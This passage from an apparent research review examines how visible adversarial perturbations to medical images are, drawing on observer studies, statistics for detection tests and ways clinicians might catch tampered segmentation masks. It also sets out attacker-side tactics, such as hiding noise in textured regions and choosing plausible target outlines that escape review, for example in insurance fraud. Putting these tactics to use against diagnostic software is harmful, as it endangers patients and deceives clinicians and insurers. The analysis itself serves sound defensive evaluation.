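The attacker may be able to hide the perturbation better by putting more of the change in textured areas, since many different full-size perturbations have the same block averages. If the software keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction, only one pixel in 16 has to change. That would raise the PSNR by 12 dB compared with changing the whole block, although isolated dots might be visible in smooth areas.

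Resizing can also weaken an attack. *CT-VDETR* describes resampling scans to a standard voxel size by interpolating between neighbouring voxels. If a new voxel lies halfway between one that the attack brightened and one that it darkened by the same amount, the two changes cancel. The gradient used to attack the original scan therefore has to account for the resampling.

### The same noise limit on three kinds of image

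*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) compared perturbations on photographs of the back of the eye, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. The researchers used substitute networks to design untargeted attacks against image classifiers. The noise limits ran from 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels.

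The first authors judged visibility by viewing a sample of attacked and original images side by side. They also calculated SSIM for every image. The table shows their description of the perturbations at a limit of 0.02 and the networks' performance, measured as area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of the classes, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| Limit of 0.02 (2.6 grey levels) | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
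|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Almost imperceptible | Visible but quite subtle | Almost imperceptible |
| AUC without an attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| AUC, single gradient-sign step | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| AUC, PGD | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AUC, single step with its pixels shuffled | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The perturbations were most noticeable on the X-rays, where AUC also fell least. However, the X-ray network started with a lower AUC, and the attacks brought it close to guessing. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels preserved the size of every change but removed almost all of the damage.

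The researchers suggest that differences in colour, uniformity, contrast and resolution could explain why visibility varied. The dense texture of the lymph-node images may have hidden the noise. Colour may also have helped hide it, because an attack can brighten one colour channel of a pixel while darkening another. If the channels changed in independent directions, brightness would typically change about two-thirds as much as in a grey image with the same perturbation limit. The study did not test these explanations separately.

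The X-ray finding also seems to conflict with the later heart-symbol study, which described perturbations at twice this limit as visually subtle. Viewing conditions might explain the difference. The earlier study reduced its X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels, while the later one used 512 × 512, so the grain would look coarser in the earlier images if both were shown at the same size. The studies also used different datasets and attacks, and in both, the researchers judged visibility themselves.

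Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues used 0.02 in the rest of their experiments because it was the highest limit that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. They recommend choosing the limit separately for each image type, explaining how visibility was judged, and publishing full-size or enlarged examples. SSIM could help with the choice, but they note there is no accepted score below which a perturbation becomes visible.

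## Studies in which people look for the change

The most direct way to learn whether a perturbation is visible is to show attacked and unaltered images to people who don't know which is which. Several groups have run such tests on photographs, microscope images and mammograms, but they asked different questions and altered the images in different ways.

### What an observer study needs

Observers must not know which images the researchers altered. This rules out the people who made the perturbations, who were the observers in the side-by-side inspection by Bortsova and colleagues.

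Researchers also have to decide whether to tell observers that scans may have been tampered with. *CT-GAN* (2019), on software that adds nodules to lung CT scans or removes them, describes a trial that tested both conditions. Three radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. They then learned about the attack and searched 20 more scans for signs that nodules had been added or removed. The first part tests whether radiologists notice tampering during ordinary work, and the second tests whether they can find it once warned. The uninformed part had to come first because the same radiologists did both.

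Unaltered images are necessary for counting false alarms. Suppose two observers each call 80% of the attacked images altered, but one also says this about 10% of the unaltered images and the other about 60%. A standard measure of sensitivity combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means an observer cannot tell the images apart. The first observer has a d′ of 2.1 and the second has 0.6. Under the usual assumptions, the first would pick the attacked image from a pair about 93% of the time, and the second about 66%.

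Even the better observer would be of limited use where attacks are rare. If one scan in 1,000 were perturbed, this observer would flag about 101 of every 1,000 scans, and at most one of those would be perturbed.

*IAP* (2025), which covers attacks that change only a patch of the image, reports a test with 28 people who had a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and could also answer that both were clean or both were attacked. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for the new attack and 94.5% for an older one. The new attack was clearly harder to spot, but we can't compare 4.2% with the usual 50% for guessing, because unsure participants could answer "both clean". If they had been required to choose one image, they might have done slightly better than guessing.

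A useful extra control is noise of the same size that doesn't mislead the network. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants saw an image briefly and chose between its true class and the attack's target class. The control images carried the same perturbation flipped upside down, which preserves its size but removes most of its effect on networks. Participants chose the target class more often when the perturbation wasn't flipped. A segmentation study should therefore also check whether the perturbation shifts the outlines that people draw.

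### How many trials are enough

Suppose an observer picks the attacked image in 10 of 20 pairs, which is the average result of guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the observer's true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. The observer might be right almost three times in four, so the result can't establish that the perturbation is invisible. More trials narrow the range:

| Correct choices | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
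|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

A small test will also often miss a real ability to see the change. An observer must get at least 15 of 20 answers right for the score to differ significantly from guessing at the usual 5% level. Someone who is truly right 60% of the time, about the rate in the test with face photographs at 8/255, would reach that score in only one test in eight, and someone who is right 70% of the time would reach it in about four in ten.

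To show that a change is imperceptible, a researcher should therefore decide beforehand how much detection would be negligible, and then show that the true rate lies within that margin. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) do this in *SCOOTER* with ratings of how modified an image looks. They count an attack as imperceptible if its average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for unaltered images. For two-way choices, a reasonable margin might be 5 percentage points on either side of 50%. Even if the observers are only guessing, a study needs about 860 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate of correct choices lies within that margin.

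Those choices must also come from enough people, since 860 answers from one person show only what that person can see. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an earlier plan by the same group, called for at least 600 people for each combination of attack and network. Each person would rate 100 images, so that each of the 3,000 altered and 3,000 unaltered images would get ten ratings. The plan added 90 people to allow for careless answers.

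The 2025 framework uses online sessions of about 18 minutes and checks that participants can see colours, understand the task and pay attention. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on everyday photographs with 346 participants and found that none was imperceptible. Three of the attacks change colours, three use image generators, and none has a noise limit, so we can't infer from this result how visible PGD noise is.

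### Noise in photographs

Redgrave and Czajka tested noise-limited attacks in January 2025 in the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The images were 224 × 224 pixel photographs of birds, with perturbations designed to fool one of two image classifiers.

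The instructions showed participants an unaltered photograph and one attacked at 8/255. A second example paired an unaltered photograph with one attacked at 1/255, to show how difficult the task could be. Each person then judged whether each of 50 images, shown one at a time, was perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each in five versions: unaltered, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

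Participants detected more than 80% of perturbations at 8/255. Each person judged ten images at each limit, so this figure comes from about 3,300 judgements and chance can't explain it. A habit of answering "perturbed" is also unlikely to explain it, because participants almost never gave that answer for the faintest perturbations, at 1/255, and probably gave it no more often for unaltered photographs.

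However, the test may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Participants had seen an example of the noise, and each photograph appeared five times, so they could compare each version with others they remembered. Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, which may also have encouraged participants to report faint signs of noise.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection for an attack on chatbots that accept images. Participants saw 50 images, half of them perturbed. They flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images at a limit of 8 grey levels and 42% at 16. Even with the doubled limit, the detection rate was only about half that in the bird study. The two studies differed in the patterns their attacks leave, the photographs and the share of altered images, so it isn't clear which factor matters most.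 But the gap is large enough that 8 grey levels can't serve as a general threshold of visibility, even for photographs.

### Noise in microscope images

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues asked a medical doctor to look for noise in images of kidney tumours. They attacked each of three image tiles with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. The doctor, who did not know the strengths, classified each result as "noise detectable" or "no noise detectable". The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate a detection threshold.

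The threshold was 0.19 for attacks on a convolutional network and 0.13 for attacks on a transformer. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these thresholds are about 48 and 33 grey levels out of 255, or four to six times the 8/255 at which most people noticed the noise in bird photographs. Dense tissue texture may have hidden the noise. The doctor may also have been reluctant to report noise without being sure, which a test requiring a choice between two images would have avoided. The study used one observer and three tiles, so the estimate could be far off for other doctors or tissue.

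An attack strength of 0.0015 reduced the convolutional network's AUC from 0.960 to 0.429. This strength is less than a hundredth of the doctor's estimated threshold, so the perturbation would remain well below the true threshold even if that were ten times lower than the estimate. On an intensity scale from 0 to 1, however, 0.0015 is only 0.4 8-bit grey levels, so saving the image at 8 bits would remove the perturbation.

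Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, described their perturbations of breast tissue images as imperceptible to trained pathologists, but their experiment did not test whether a pathologist could see them. They selected 20 images that contained tumour cells and that a network classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly afterwards. One pathologist, who did not know the original labels, judged whether tumour cells were present in the original and perturbed versions. The researchers used two copies of each pair to allow for inconsistency in the pathologist's labelling.

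In the two sets, the pathologist correctly labelled 17 and 18 of the 20 originals, and 18 of the 20 perturbed images both times. This suggests the perturbation did not change the diagnosis. Nobody asked the pathologist whether any image looked noisy, so the result would have been the same if the noise had been obvious but had not affected the diagnosis. All 20 images also contained tumour cells, so an observer who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20 out of 20.

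In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), ten radiologists read 720 mammography examinations at nine levels of sharpness, from unaltered to severely blurred. Blurring made the borders of masses less distinct but did not affect how well the radiologists diagnosed soft-tissue lesions. It did impair their diagnosis of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits). A radiologist can therefore reach the same diagnosis on a visibly altered image, depending on what they are looking for.

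Studies from 2026 have mostly continued to measure something other than whether people can detect the change. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), clinicians often judged that an attack had preserved the diagnostic content. In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns rated the realism and clinical risk of attacks on models that describe medical images. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a limit of 20 and, based on side-by-side examples, called the changes visually imperceptible, but they also wrote that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on another set of tissue images.

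### Mammograms with tissue added or removed

In the most detailed study of expert readers, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used a different kind of change. They trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images misled a diagnostic network in 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

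Five breast radiologists then labelled images as real, not real or unsure. They began with 100 images that they knew were real, then saw 100 more real images without being told their status. The main test contained 436 images, half of them altered. The radiologists then trained on 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and took a second test with 440 new images. The table gives the share of images that each radiologist labelled correctly in the two tests.

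| Reader's experience | Altered images, before training | Altered images, after | Real images, before | Real images, after | All images, before | All images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% | 53% | 46% |

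Before training, the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. This range can mislead because it leaves out their errors on real images. The reader with 13 years of experience caught more altered images than the one with 12 years, but also failed to recognise about a third of the real images as real. The least experienced reader did about as well overall as chance.

Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years of experience. After training, the reader with 13 years correctly identified 14 percentage points more of the altered images but 16 points fewer of the real ones, and so seems to have become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. Average accuracy across all readers and images was 64% both before and after training.

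False alarms were common even when none of the images had been altered. In the second set of 100 real mammograms, the readers recognised between 53% and 92% as real. A hospital that asked its radiologists to watch for tampering might therefore have to investigate many untouched scans.

How much readers differ also matters for the design of future studies. *CT-GAN* argues that adding more radiologists to its panel of three would probably not change the results, because their diagnoses largely agreed. But the mammography readers varied so much in how many altered images they detected that a different panel of three could have given a very different average.

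These detection rates don't apply to faint noise, because the readers were looking for implausible tissue in places that matter for diagnosis. Adversarial noise leaves the anatomy in place and may cover the whole image. The same caution applies to a 2026 study, described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, in which radiologists struggled to tell real X-rays from entirely AI-generated ones.

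### A wrong mask as a clue to tampering

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses invisible noise, because the network's answer won't match the image. In segmentation, the mismatch can be obvious. A radiologist who sees a heart symbol drawn over a chest X-ray will know that something is wrong without seeing any noise. Catching an attack this way therefore doesn't show whether the perturbation itself is visible.

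An attacker can respond by choosing a more plausible target. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) did this for street scenes in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*. They noted that many attacks damage the mask so badly that they are easy to spot. To hide pedestrians, they aimed to give each pedestrian pixel its second most likely label, such as wall or pavement, and leave all other labels unchanged. With a noise limit of 10 grey levels, the attack relabelled 74.7% of pedestrian pixels on Cityscapes and preserved 91.4% of the other labels. The masks still contained remnants of pedestrians, so a careful viewer might have noticed a problem.

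Attacks on medical images have produced segmentations closer to their target masks. The target masks that Ozbulak and colleagues took from other images had realistic shapes but could still be in the wrong place. A mask from another skin photograph, for example, may cover healthy skin and leave out part of the visible lesion.

A target that follows the real structure and errs slightly in one direction would be harder to recognise. Suppose a round thyroid nodule is 20 mm across and the attacked network draws its outline 2 mm inside the true edge. The nodule then measures 16 mm, which makes its area 36% too small and its volume, if it is a sphere, 49% too small. The Dice score between the false and true masks is still 0.78. The U-Net in the thyroid ultrasound study averaged 0.76 before any attack, so this error would be no larger than the network's ordinary ones. The heart-symbol study showed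 that modest resizing is also easy for the attacker.

A clinician who noticed the error would probably correct the outline and blame the software. That would protect the patient but leave the attack undiscovered.

Clinicians are most likely to check the software's outline when they have to approve it before treatment, as in radiotherapy planning. If the software reports only a volume or diameter, they have no outline to compare with the scan and may notice an error only when the number conflicts with an earlier measurement. Checking a three-dimensional mask can mean going through hundreds of slices, which a busy clinician may not do.

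This safeguard is weaker still against insurance fraud, because the provider's own staff could be the attackers and an insurer that processes claims automatically might never show the image to a clinician. Some results also can't be verified by looking. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the example of a predicted response to therapy, which a pathologist can't check because the outcome only becomes known later. The same applies to a prognosis that another program calculates from a tumour outline, even though a clinician can compare the outline itself with the scan.

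### Applying these results to targeted segmentation attacks

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no observer study of a targeted segmentation attack. The evidence on how visible these attacks are therefore consists of calculated distances between the original and altered images, the researchers' own inspection of the images, and tests of other kinds of change.

The bird study is the most relevant warning for attacks with a noise limit, because a segmentation attack can spread similar grain across an image. But its participants looked at small colour photographs, whereas a radiologist would see a larger grey image and could adjust the display window. The test on kidney tumours suggests that texture might raise the threshold severalfold. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon similarly suggest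 that speckle and variation between frames may make attacks on ultrasound harder to see. We don't know where chest X-rays fall in this range.

None of these tests covers ASMA's isolated peaks of more than 40 grey levels, or the broad shading that a frequency attack can add to a CT scan.

A direct test could use the heart-symbol attack at its five noise limits. Radiologists would see each patient's X-ray only once, either unaltered or altered at a randomly chosen noise limit, much as Makino and colleagues assigned their levels of blur. About half of the images would be unaltered, and some of the rest would carry shuffled noise of the same size. The radiologists would first outline the heart without knowing about the attack, then learn about it and look for tampering in new images. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) describes a simpler test, in which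 three radiologists rated the likelihood of cancer and judged whether each image was real or modified.

Plotting the detection rate against the IoU with the target mask would then give a trade-off curve based on what readers see. In a final round, the researchers could overlay the network's mask on each new X-ray to measure how often readers catch the attack from the outline alone. The targets would include both heart symbols and modestly resized hearts.
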